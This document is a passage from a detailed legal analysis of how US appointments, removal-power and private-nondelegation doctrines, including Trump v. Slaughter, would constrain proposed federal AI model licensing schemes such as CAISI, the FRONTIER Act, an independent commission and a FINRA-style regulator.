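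Lower courts have split on a similar question about special counsels, the prosecutors whom attorneys general appoint for sensitive cases. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the appointment of Robert Mueller. In 2024 Judge Aileen Cannon, in Florida, dismissed the classified-documents case against Donald Trump because she found no statute authorizing Jack Smith's appointment.

The FRONTIER Act and the Great American draft both pass this test, since each expressly provides for appointment by the Secretary. CAISI's present director is in a weaker position because no statute mentions the job. That does not matter as long as the director only tests models and gives advice, because employees can do both. It would matter if, for example, the Secretary gave the director power to refuse export licenses. The government's best answer would be a provision in NIST's founding law that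 lets the Secretary appoint the institute's officers and employees, but that argument would work only while CAISI remained part of NIST.

### Four possible signatures

Under a licensing law, the validity of the refusal letter to the developer in the example could depend on the signature at the bottom.

If a staff scientist's refusal is final, the developer should win a challenge to it. The scientist exercises significant authority, probably got the job through ordinary federal hiring, and has no superior who can change the result. A right to appeal to the Secretary would solve only part of the problem. *Freytag* and *Lucia* show that an official whose decisions others may review can still be an officer, so the Secretary would still have to appoint the scientist. The easier solution is for the scientist to write a recommendation and for someone else to sign the letter.

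A CAISI director appointed by the Secretary under a statute could sign a license refusal if the Secretary could review it. If the statute made the director's decision final within the executive branch, *Arthrex* would apply, and the director would need Senate confirmation. A statute that said nothing about review would probably survive under *Braidwood*. Today's director could not refuse a license, since neither a statute nor a valid delegation gives the office that power.

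Under the FRONTIER Act, panels of experts would advise the Under Secretary on which auditors to license. Advisers are not officers, so almost anyone may select them. If a panel's vote instead decided a developer's application, the panel would resemble the Task Force in *Braidwood*. The Secretary would have to appoint its members under a statute that allowed it, and would need power over the result. If the Under Secretary chose the members, the vote would be invalid even if the Secretary could review it.

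Congress might try to avoid the problem by hiring experts for a single case. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants when asked was not an officer, because the duties were occasional and temporary. That reasoning might cover a panel that met once to assess one model, but it would be much less likely to cover a standing list of experts who decided every application.

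The Secretary of Commerce may issue a final refusal because the President nominated him and the Senate confirmed him. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic had several legal weaknesses, but he was a proper official to sign it.

The Secretary does not have to rerun the tests or read every page of the file. In the *Morgan* cases of the 1930s and 1940s, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence but may rely on subordinates to sift and summarize it. Judges also rarely let challengers question Cabinet members about how carefully they read the file. The Secretary could therefore sign refusals prepared almost entirely by CAISI's scientists, provided the Secretary made the decision.

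### A right of review that nobody uses

A Secretary of Commerce is unlikely to study dozens of license applications a year, and the Constitution does not require it. Roberts wrote in *Arthrex* that the patent director need not review every decision, as long as the director has the discretion to do so.

The sequel to *Arthrex* shows how little review can be enough. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the patent director could decide whether to rehear it. The post was vacant, so Drew Hirshfeld, a career official performing the director's duties, denied the request in a short order without detailed reasons. The federal appeals court for patent cases upheld the denial in 2022, leaving Arthrex's patent claims invalid even though the company had won its constitutional case.

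The Secretary's power to review decisions can matter even if the Secretary never uses it. The director of CAISI would know that the Secretary could reverse a decision, and the public could hold the Secretary responsible for letting it stand. The Court relied on that kind of accountability in *Arthrex*. Critics, including Justice Thomas in his dissent, thought the patent judges already had enough supervision and that the majority had invented a new requirement.

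For an AI license, the timing of the Secretary's review matters more than its frequency. If the Secretary takes a month too long to overturn a refusal, the developer loses a month of sales, but during the same delay in overturning an approval, the developer may publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall. In *Braidwood*, the Secretary had at least a year to act before a recommendation took effect. A licensing law could set a short waiting period, perhaps ten days, between CAISI's approval and the release. Without one, a developer's rival or a safety group could argue that the Secretary did not really control approvals.

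The same principle limits efforts to protect CAISI from political pressure. Congress could not make the center's safety findings final and leave the Secretary only to announce them, unless the center's head had Senate confirmation. It could, however, require the Secretary to publish CAISI's assessment and explain any disagreement with it. Similarly, if the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the FRONTIER Act requires the written finding behind a final emergency order to include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary would still decide, but would find it harder to hide a result or contradict it without explanation.

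### What happens when the signature is invalid

As in other suits against agencies, a developer that proves an Appointments Clause violation usually wins only a new decision. In *Lucia* the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed official. It also barred the original judge from holding that hearing, even if he had since received a valid appointment, because someone who had already decided the case could not be expected to look at it afresh.

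The remedy was narrower in *Arthrex* because the patent judges' appointments were valid and the only defect was the lack of review. The Court made their decisions reviewable and did not order a new hearing. If a validly appointed CAISI director with too much power refused an AI developer approval, the developer could expect the same remedy. The Secretary would review the refusal and might leave it in place.

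This makes the claim more useful against a shutdown order than against a license refusal. If a court sets aside a shutdown order, the developer can switch its model back on while the government starts again, whereas a developer whose refusal is set aside still has no license and must wait for another decision. A developer would be in a similar position if a third party successfully challenged its approval, although the court might leave the approval in force while the agency corrected the error.

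In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Court held that a person who makes a timely objection to an appointment is entitled to a decision on it, and to relief if it succeeds. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Court let Social Security claimants raise the objection for the first time in court, partly because their agency hearings were informal and not adversarial. So a developer in a more formal licensing dispute should object as soon as the hearing begins.

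The FRONTIER Act would generally bar courts from reviewing a provisional emergency order, but it would preserve claims that the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act is unconstitutional. An Appointments Clause objection could therefore be one of the few claims open to a developer while a provisional order is in force, but it would be weak because the Secretary must sign the order.

### Ratification

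The government can often avoid a new proceeding by having an official with proper authority adopt the earlier decision, which lawyers call ratification. In 2016 a career official at the Food and Drug Administration signed the rule that brought e-cigarettes under federal tobacco law, and vaping businesses argued that only a properly appointed officer could issue it. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, whom the Senate had confirmed, later ratified the rule. In *Moose Jooce v. FDA* (2020) the federal appeals court in Washington held that this cured any defect.

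The Secretary could also ratify a refusal signed by a staff scientist. Courts generally expect the ratifying official to know what was decided and to make a real judgment about it, though they rarely demand much evidence that the official did so. Ratification is less useful after a flawed hearing. If an improperly appointed judge heard the developer's witnesses, *Lucia* suggests they should be heard again.

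Ratification can also come too late. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission needed the Solicitor General's permission to ask the Supreme Court to hear a case, but filed its request without it. The Solicitor General approved the request after the filing deadline, and the Court held that this was too late because the Solicitor General could no longer have filed the request by then. Suppose a licensing law gave the government 60 days to refuse an application and otherwise granted it automatically. If a scientist signed the refusal on day 50 and the Secretary ratified it on day 90, the developer could argue that it already had a license.

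### Acting officials

CAISI has had several vacancies, which raise a different set of problems. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 controls who may temporarily fill a job that requires Senate confirmation. The deputy normally takes over, but the President may instead choose another Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the same agency. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days, and longer while the Senate considers a nominee.

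If a law or regulation gives a duty to one office alone and someone ineligible under these rules performs it, the action has no legal force, and nobody may ratify it. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary the power over emergency orders, which probably makes it a duty of this kind. A validly serving acting Secretary could sign such an order, but if they had stayed past the time limit, the order would be void, and a later Secretary would have to issue a new one.

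The 1998 law does not cover jobs that the Secretary fills without Senate confirmation, such as Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary could appoint a replacement, but anyone filling the job temporarily would be making rules and licensing auditors, and so would need a valid appointment as an officer. An acting director like Raman might already have one, because federal law requires the Senate to confirm the head of NIST. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), the Court let commissioned military officers serve as judges without a second appointment, and testing AI models is close to NIST's existing work.

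Congress could make the CAISI director a Senate-confirmed officer who could issue final decisions, but the job would then fall under the 1998 law. Once the time limit for an acting director expired, only the Secretary could perform the duties that belonged to the director alone. Given how often CAISI's leadership changed in 2026, the Secretary might still sign many of the licenses.

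## An independent AI commission after Trump v. Slaughter

The President can fire the Commerce Secretary, who would sign emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, at any time. In 2023 several senators wanted a regulator more independent of the White House. The usual American design was a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can still create a commission to license AI, but it almost certainly cannot give the commissioners that protection.

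### The commission proposals

On September 7, 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released a framework for an AI law. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to register with an "independent oversight body". To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

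The license would apparently have covered the company and its safety practices, not each new model. The framework did not specify who would run the body or whether the President could dismiss them, and it described independence only from industry. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The testing bill he and Hawley introduced in 2025 assigned the work to the Secretary of Energy, whom the President can fire at will.

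Two other Senate bills from 2023 described their regulators more fully. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act would have created a five-member commission to regulate online platforms, including services that offer AI-generated content. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, would have required the largest platforms to hold a license, which a five-member commission could revoke for repeated serious violations. Both bills limited how many commissioners could come from one party, and neither became law.

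Supporters of independent commissions wanted experts to stay in office long enough to learn the subject and to decide cases without fear of the White House. They also worried about favoritism. The Center for American Progress has the same worry about approving AI releases by White House request. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* describes the danger of a regulator that a President could use to target enemies and reward allies.

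### From *Myers* to *Collins*

The Constitution sets out how federal officers are appointed, but impeachment is the only way it provides to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Wilson's firing of a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court held that the power to remove executive officers belongs to the President.

Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* created a large exception. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. It reasoned that the FTC did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and exercised no executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on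 the same pattern.

The Court began to narrow the exception in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), when it struck down two layers of protection from removal. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove members of the accounting board, and only for cause, and the justices assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for cause. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court held that Congress could not protect an agency's sole director from removal without cause. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it applied that rule to the director of the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

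These cases left *Humphrey's Executor* in place for commissions. In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's constitutional problem by replacing its single director with a multimember body. When the senators proposed their regulators in 2023, a five-member commission was therefore the legally safest way to make a regulator independent.

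### The decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the clause that vests "the executive Power" in one President. A President needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and Roberts reasoned that the President can answer to voters for their conduct only if free to dismiss them. He found support in the First Congress, which in 1789 treated the removal of department heads as a power the President already had. He also wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties is using the President's power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis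 about it". On this view, the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies.

That reasoning would clearly apply to an AI commission that could refuse a license. The commission would write testing rules, decide applications and probably sue developers that released models without permission. The majority also gave little weight to the century-long history of similar agencies. Roberts compared these agencies to the nearly 300 legislative vetoes that Congress had enacted before the Court rejected the device in *Chadha*.

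Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the President. She found the founding-era evidence mixed and stressed that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years. The two sides disagreed most about accountability. Roberts thought it must run through the President, while Sotomayor thought Congress could balance it against impartiality and expertise. Roberts doubted that this balance worked in practice, since agencies freed from the President often become more dependent on Congress.

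The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power. It left open the status of the Tax Court and similar tribunals, and did not discuss lower-ranking officers or civil servants. Justice Thomas refused to join the part of the opinion that left room for exceptions.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that it would give Presidents control over broad powers that Congress had meant for independent commissions. He proposed enforcing the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly. A vague AI licensing standard might therefore be harder to defend after *Slaughter*, because the President would ultimately control the discretion it created.

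Congress might add removal protection to an AI law anyway. In earlier cases the Court struck down the invalid protection and left the agency's powers intact, so the likely result is a licensing commission under presidential control. Lawmakers who would not accept that could include a clause ending the licensing power if a court strikes down the protection. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a plurality in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) that courts should generally follow such clauses.

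### Whether an AI commission could use the Federal Reserve's exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court preserved removal protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which no court had yet examined. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office during her lawsuit because she had received no proper notice or chance to respond.

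Roberts, again writing for the majority, upheld the protection because he concluded that the Federal Reserve carries on a tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics, going back to the First Bank of the United States. The First Congress chartered that bank in 1791, and its directors answered to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit. The Second Bank followed in 1816 with similar independence.

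Supporters of an AI commission could apply Hamilton's argument to safety testing. If people suspected that the White House had influenced a model's test results, they would have little reason to trust the license. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor similarly saw no reason to limit the exception to monetary policy.

But the *Cook* majority relied on a specific history as well as the benefits of independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when other agencies claim an exception. There is little early precedent for an AI commission. Under the Patent Act of 1790, the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General decided which inventions deserved a patent, and the President could fire all three. An 1838 law that had federal judges appoint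 steamboat boiler inspectors is a closer example of safety licensing, but Congress passed it almost half a century after the founding, and the inspectors wrote no national rules.

Congress also could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Court warned that it was not approving new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and licensing AI models would clearly be such a power.

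Congress could still create a testing office that assists Congress itself and publishes reports, and protect the office's leaders from removal by the President. *Slaughter* expressly allows independent agencies that only help Congress with its own work. The office could not decide who gets a license, however, and Congress probably could not make a failing grade block a release automatically. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law under which the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, calculated budget cuts that the President had to carry out.

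Congress could also create a specialized court to hear appeals from developers refused a license, with judges whom the President could not freely dismiss. *Slaughter* leaves open whether that protection is constitutional. The court would be easiest to defend if it only decided disputes between developers and the government, and never wrote rules or brought cases. Even if the judges kept their protection, they would mostly review refusals, because a developer that gets its license has no reason to appeal.

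### What Congress can still require

A President who can dismiss any commissioner could threaten or replace those who resisted him. He could use that power to make an AI commission refuse a strong model from a company whose chief executive has criticized him, and approve a poorly tested model from a friendly company. Congress could still make it harder for him to get either decision.

Fixed terms would do little to make commissioners independent. A footnote in *Cook* explains that a term without removal protection only caps an official's time in office, so the President could dismiss a commissioner a week into a seven-year term. Fixed terms would mainly require even a loyal commissioner to win another Senate vote to stay on when the term ended.

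**Expertise requirements** limit whom the President can choose. In *Myers*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office if they leave the President a real choice. Congress could require several commissioners to have experience in computer security or in testing AI systems. An expert may find it harder to defend a baseless license refusal, but can still give in to pressure. The requirement also would not stop the President from firing one expert and appointing a more compliant one.

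Voting rules are stronger. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission acts. A law might require four votes from a five-member commission to approve a model and limit the President's party to three seats. A company friendly with the President would then need at least one vote from outside the President's party. If the President fired the minority commissioners, the remaining three could not approve any model.

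The same rule would not help the critic's company, because an empty seat would block its license too. Congress could instead grant a license automatically after 90 days unless four commissioners voted to refuse. That would protect the critic's company, but it would also let the friendly company's model through if the commission had too few members to refuse it. Congress would have to choose between these risks. Vacancies are a realistic concern, since by June 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

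Requiring the commission to explain its decisions publicly would help the critic more. Congress could make it publish its staff's findings and respond to them, much as it could make the Commerce Secretary respond to CAISI's. A company denied a license could then challenge the response in court. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the reason was contrived. Courts are less likely to review a decision to grant a license, because few outsiders could show the concrete injury needed to sue.

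**A formal hearing** would also limit private pressure on commissioners. In formal cases, the APA bars interested people outside an agency from discussing the merits privately with its decision-makers. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court applied the ban to the President and White House staff. *Slaughter* makes that ruling easier to attack, but *Myers* gives it some support. In *Myers*, Taft wrote that a President might not properly be able to control how an executive tribunal decides a particular case, though he could fire its members afterward because of the decision. Even if Taft's distinction survives, commissioners would know when they voted that the President could fire them over the result.

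Inspectors general and reports to Congress matter most when the commission approves the friendly company's model and nobody can sue. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could investigate who had contacted the commissioners. A duty to send test results to congressional committees at once could expose a bad approval while lawmakers still had time to respond. But neither could stop the release. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to being fired. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen without giving Congress the notice required by law. A judge found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

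Even with several of these safeguards in place, the President would have more influence than when commissioners were protected from removal. The safeguards work best when they create a public record or require more votes than the President's party can supply.

### Whether party-balance rules would survive

Limits on how many commissioners can come from one party are now weaker in practice and more legally doubtful. Sotomayor pointed out that a President can evade such a limit by firing everyone from the other party and leaving the seats empty.

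A President could also argue that the party limit is unconstitutional because the Appointments Clause gives him the choice of nominees. *Slaughter* did not decide this, but the majority wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a President with officials he cannot work with. A party limit is also hard to defend as a competence requirement, because it rules out many qualified people for their politics.

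Defenders of the party limit would answer that it leaves thousands of possible nominees and that the President may fire any appointee who disappoints him. They could also cite similar limits dating back at least to the Civil Service Commission in 1883. After *Slaughter*, a history that began so late may not persuade the majority. A challenge to the limit would be serious, and Congress should not design an AI commission that works only if it survives.

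A developer might struggle to get a court to rule on the limit on members from one party. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to decide a similar challenge to the Federal Election Commission because it could not tell whether the rule had changed the President's choices. Courts would have a clearer case if a President openly nominated too many members of one party.

### Administrative law judges and civil servants

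If the AI law required a formal hearing, an administrative law judge would probably hear the evidence first. An agency can remove such a judge only for good cause, as determined by the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members also had removal protection. Lower courts disagreed about this double protection before *Slaughter*. The Fifth Circuit held it unconstitutional for the SEC's judges in *Jarkesy v. SEC* (2022), while the Ninth Circuit upheld it for Labor Department judges in *Decker Coal v. Pehringer* (2021). In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would stop defending the double protection.

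*Slaughter* both strengthens and weakens the case for the judges' removal protection. If the President can now dismiss the Board's members at will, the judges have only one layer of protection, rather than the two struck down in *Free Enterprise Fund*. The Court also allowed limits on removing some lower-ranking officers in *United States v. Perkins* (1886) and *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which *Slaughter* did not overrule. But the *Slaughter* majority treated in-house adjudication as executive power and quoted James Madison on a chain of dependence that reaches "the lowest officers".

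An agency judge's protection from removal is more likely to survive if the judge only hears evidence and proposes a decision, while the commission sets policy and makes the final decision. A developer that was refused a license could challenge the protection to delay the case, but if it won, it might face a judge who had more reason to fear the President.

Most of the people testing models would be civil servants, whom the law protects from arbitrary dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she was struck by the breadth of *Slaughter* and by its failure to make an exception for these protections, but the ruling does not abolish them. A scientist who only measures what a model can do has a better claim to protection than an official who decides whether it may be released, because the scientist exercises little or no presidential power.

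The President may be able to remove such employees without a constitutional ruling. Gorsuch described a 2026 regulation that moved tens of thousands of positions into a policy-related category without the usual protections. An AI law could exclude testing staff from that category. Their reports would then be more useful as evidence if the commission refused to license a safe model or licensed a dangerous one.

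### What a developer gains by proving an unlawful removal limit

If Congress protects the commissioners from removal despite *Slaughter*, and they refuse to license the developer's 3 × 10^26 model, the developer could probably prove that the protection was unconstitutional and still not get a license, or even a new decision.

In *Collins*, shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged a 2012 deal in which the Federal Housing Finance Agency agreed to send nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. They argued that the deal should be undone because the law unconstitutionally restricted the president's power to fire the agency's director. The Supreme Court agreed that the restriction was unconstitutional but refused to void the deal automatically. The agency's confirmed directors had been properly appointed, so they had authority to act, and the invalid limit on firing them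 did not take that authority away.

The shareholders had to show that the limit on firing the director had itself harmed them. The Court gave examples, such as a President who publicly criticized a director's decision and said he would fire the director if the law allowed it. Trump later wrote a letter saying he would have fired the director he inherited and would have released the two companies from government control. The lower courts still dismissed the claim.

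The AI developer would have an even harder time showing harm from a removal restriction, because a President who knows about *Slaughter* has no reason to keep a commissioner he wants to remove. An appointment defect would help the developer more, because it can lead to a new hearing, as in *Lucia*, while a removal defect normally leaves the original refusal in place under *Collins*.

A developer might do better by suing before the commission decides. *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) lets companies take some constitutional challenges to an agency's structure straight to a federal trial court. In *Space Exploration Technologies v. NLRB* (2025), the appeals court in New Orleans blocked labor cases against SpaceX and two other companies because of the removal protections for NLRB officials. Other appeals courts have refused similar requests, including the one in Denver in *Leachco v. Consumer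 Product Safety Commission* (2024).

Like an appointment claim, such a suit is more useful to a company fighting a shutdown order than to a license applicant, which needs the commission to finish its work. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects some companies to argue instead that an agency cannot keep powers Congress gave it on the assumption that it would be independent. That claim could threaten the whole licensing system, but it is unlikely to succeed because the Court usually strikes down only the removal limit.

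## A FINRA-style private regulator and private model evaluators

Several proposals from 2026 would give much of AI regulation to a private body instead of a federal commission. They copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 securities brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerages must join FINRA to stay in business, and their fees fund it. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organization.

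The President could not fire the members of a private board the way he can now fire commissioners. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate only under real government supervision, and the President could fire the supervisors.

### The plans of 2026

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA-style regulator for frontier AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that competition leads developers to cut safety work and that antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on limits. Compulsory membership would hold them all to the same rules. He suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that nearly every leading developer had already joined.

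The idea spread quickly, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026). Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper and called its version a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which he wanted working before the end of the year. Its board would include independent technical experts, and government agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests. Google and Hassabis both wanted the rules to cover foreign models.

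Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's own plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July, but that nobody had settled which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or how the SEC would supervise it. The SEC has more experience overseeing private regulators than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats.

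The administration also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An executive order could not have made membership compulsory, because only Congress can do that. Thomas suggests that the President could start with a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect such agreements from antitrust suits, and then buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. A body that developers could refuse to join would have little government power, so the private nondelegation doctrine would hardly apply. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the "constitutional hinge" is the moment when Congress makes participation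 compulsory.

### Thomas's design

Thomas's July article has the most detailed plan. Under it, Congress would require every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations to follow the private regulator's rules. The supervising agency would update that threshold, because members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Thomas would build the agency from the part of CAISI that tests models and keep it in the Commerce Department.

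Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The developers would elect the industry governors, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. The supervisor could veto a candidate but would not have to confirm one. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

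The body's technical staff would draft rules, which would take effect only after the board and then the supervisor approved them. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. To keep a political appointee from using this power to take over the drafting, Thomas would require the supervisor to stay within subjects listed in the statute, give reasons and defend its changes in court.

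A separate enforcement staff would examine developers' work, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own employees would use it. If the developer in the running example disputed a failing result, the staff would first try to reach an agreement with it on repairs. A hearing would follow only if that failed, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the supervisor.

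A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for all this. Thomas expects the body to need engineers who cost about $1 million a year each, and doubts that Congress would let a federal agency pay that much.

### Licensed auditors in the House bills

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act would use private evaluators in a more limited way. Independent verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would audit the largest developers, but neither bill makes a release depend on their approval. Federal law has similarly required public companies to hire private accountants since the 1930s. An accountant's unfavorable opinion can seriously hurt a company, but the accountant cannot order the company to do anything. The auditors' role in these bills is therefore unlikely to violate the private nondelegation doctrine.

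The risk would increase if Congress attached legal consequences to the audit. California's SB-813, a bill Thomas describes in his April article, would let licensed verification organizations give developers some protection from lawsuits. If Congress copied that idea, a private auditor's decision could prevent an injured person from recovering damages. The federal bill would need to let a federal official withdraw a certificate the auditor issued, not just the auditor's license.

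### The private nondelegation doctrine

The doctrine rests partly on the separation of powers and partly on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). Due process was prominent in *Carter Coal* (1936), where large coal producers had helped set wages and hours for their smaller competitors. The Supreme Court objected that private people may have interests "adverse to the interests of others in the same business".

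Congress rewrote the law, and the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Regional boards of producers could still propose minimum coal prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court accepted the boards because they worked under the commission's authority.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied that reasoning to the Universal Service Administrative Company, the private nonprofit that estimates how much the telephone subsidy fund needs. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, may revise its estimates and sets the rate that carriers pay. The challengers complained that the FCC approved whatever the company sent. The majority answered that the company's recommendations still needed the FCC's approval to take effect, and that this was enough "regardless of how freely given" the approval was. Like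 the patent director in *Arthrex*, the FCC needs the power to say no but does not have to use it often.

The hardest recent cases concern horse racing. In 2020 Congress empowered a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's judgment.

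The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the law unconstitutional in 2022 for that reason. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using language from the statute that governs FINRA. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree that this change fixed the constitutional problem with the Authority's rulemaking.

### Where the appeals courts divide

The courts disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in June that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and sue, "all without the FTC's say-so". An administrative law judge and the FTC could review a fine only at the end of the process. By then the fine would usually be in force, and an accused trainer might already have settled to avoid the risk. The court declared the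 enforcement provisions unconstitutional in all their applications.

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It relied on the later review by the judge and the FTC, and on the FTC's power to make new rules requiring the Authority to ask permission before bringing a case. The challengers also attacked the whole statute, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The decision therefore leaves room for a later claim by someone whom the Authority punished without adequate review.

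The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the law, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*. Eleven months later, when TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go* (2026) appeared, the Eighth Circuit had not yet heard new arguments. Losing parties in the Fifth and Sixth Circuit cases asked the Supreme Court for review, and the Justice Department joined them in challenging the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The petitions were pending on September 8, 2026.

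In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (November 2024), the D.C. Circuit considered FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited hearing for allegedly violating an earlier order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the merits, and a brokerage expelled from FINRA can rarely stay in business. The court held that expelling Alpine before SEC review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, and it barred FINRA from doing so. It let the hearing continue because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would cause irreparable harm.

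Alpine wanted the whole proceeding stopped and asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined in June 2025. FINRA has since changed its expulsion rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer.

If Congress created a FINRA-style regulator for AI without specifying which court would hear challenges, a developer would have good reason to sue in the Fifth Circuit. SpaceX, which is based in Texas and owns the developer xAI, could easily do so. Congress could instead send all such cases to the D.C. Circuit, whose approach is more permissive toward private regulators.

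### Writing the tests

A private body can draft a voluntary safety test without government review. If developers must take the test, *Adkins* and *Consumers' Research* require an official to approve it before it takes effect, and the official must be able to reject or change it on policy grounds. A law telling the official to approve any test "consistent with this Act" would repeat the mistake in the original horse-racing statute, because the official could not reject a test on policy grounds.

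Thomas's limits on the supervisor could cause the same problem if Congress worded them badly. The statute could safely confine the supervisor to the subjects the body covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the supervisor would need the power to lower a 30% failure threshold that it thought too lenient.

Prior approval is awkward for tests that need frequent updates. FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. In April Thomas wanted updates to AI testing benchmarks to work the same way. By July he had concluded that the supervisor must approve every new rule, which fits the language of *Consumers' Research* better.

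Two arrangements could save time. First, the supervisor could approve a testing method and a passing score, then let the staff write new questions within them. That would also let the staff keep the questions secret, so that developers could not train models on the answers. Second, Congress could treat the supervisor's silence as approval after a short period. The FCC's rules treat 14 days of silence as approval of the figures behind the telephone charge, and the Supreme Court upheld that system. A judge might be less comfortable with silent approval of a rule that could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market.

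### Certifying a result

How much official review a private evaluator's certificate needs depends on its legal effect. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 35% of a set of simulated attacks, the report is evidence, and no official needs to review the figure before the evaluator submits it. An official who relies on the report should still let the developer dispute it.

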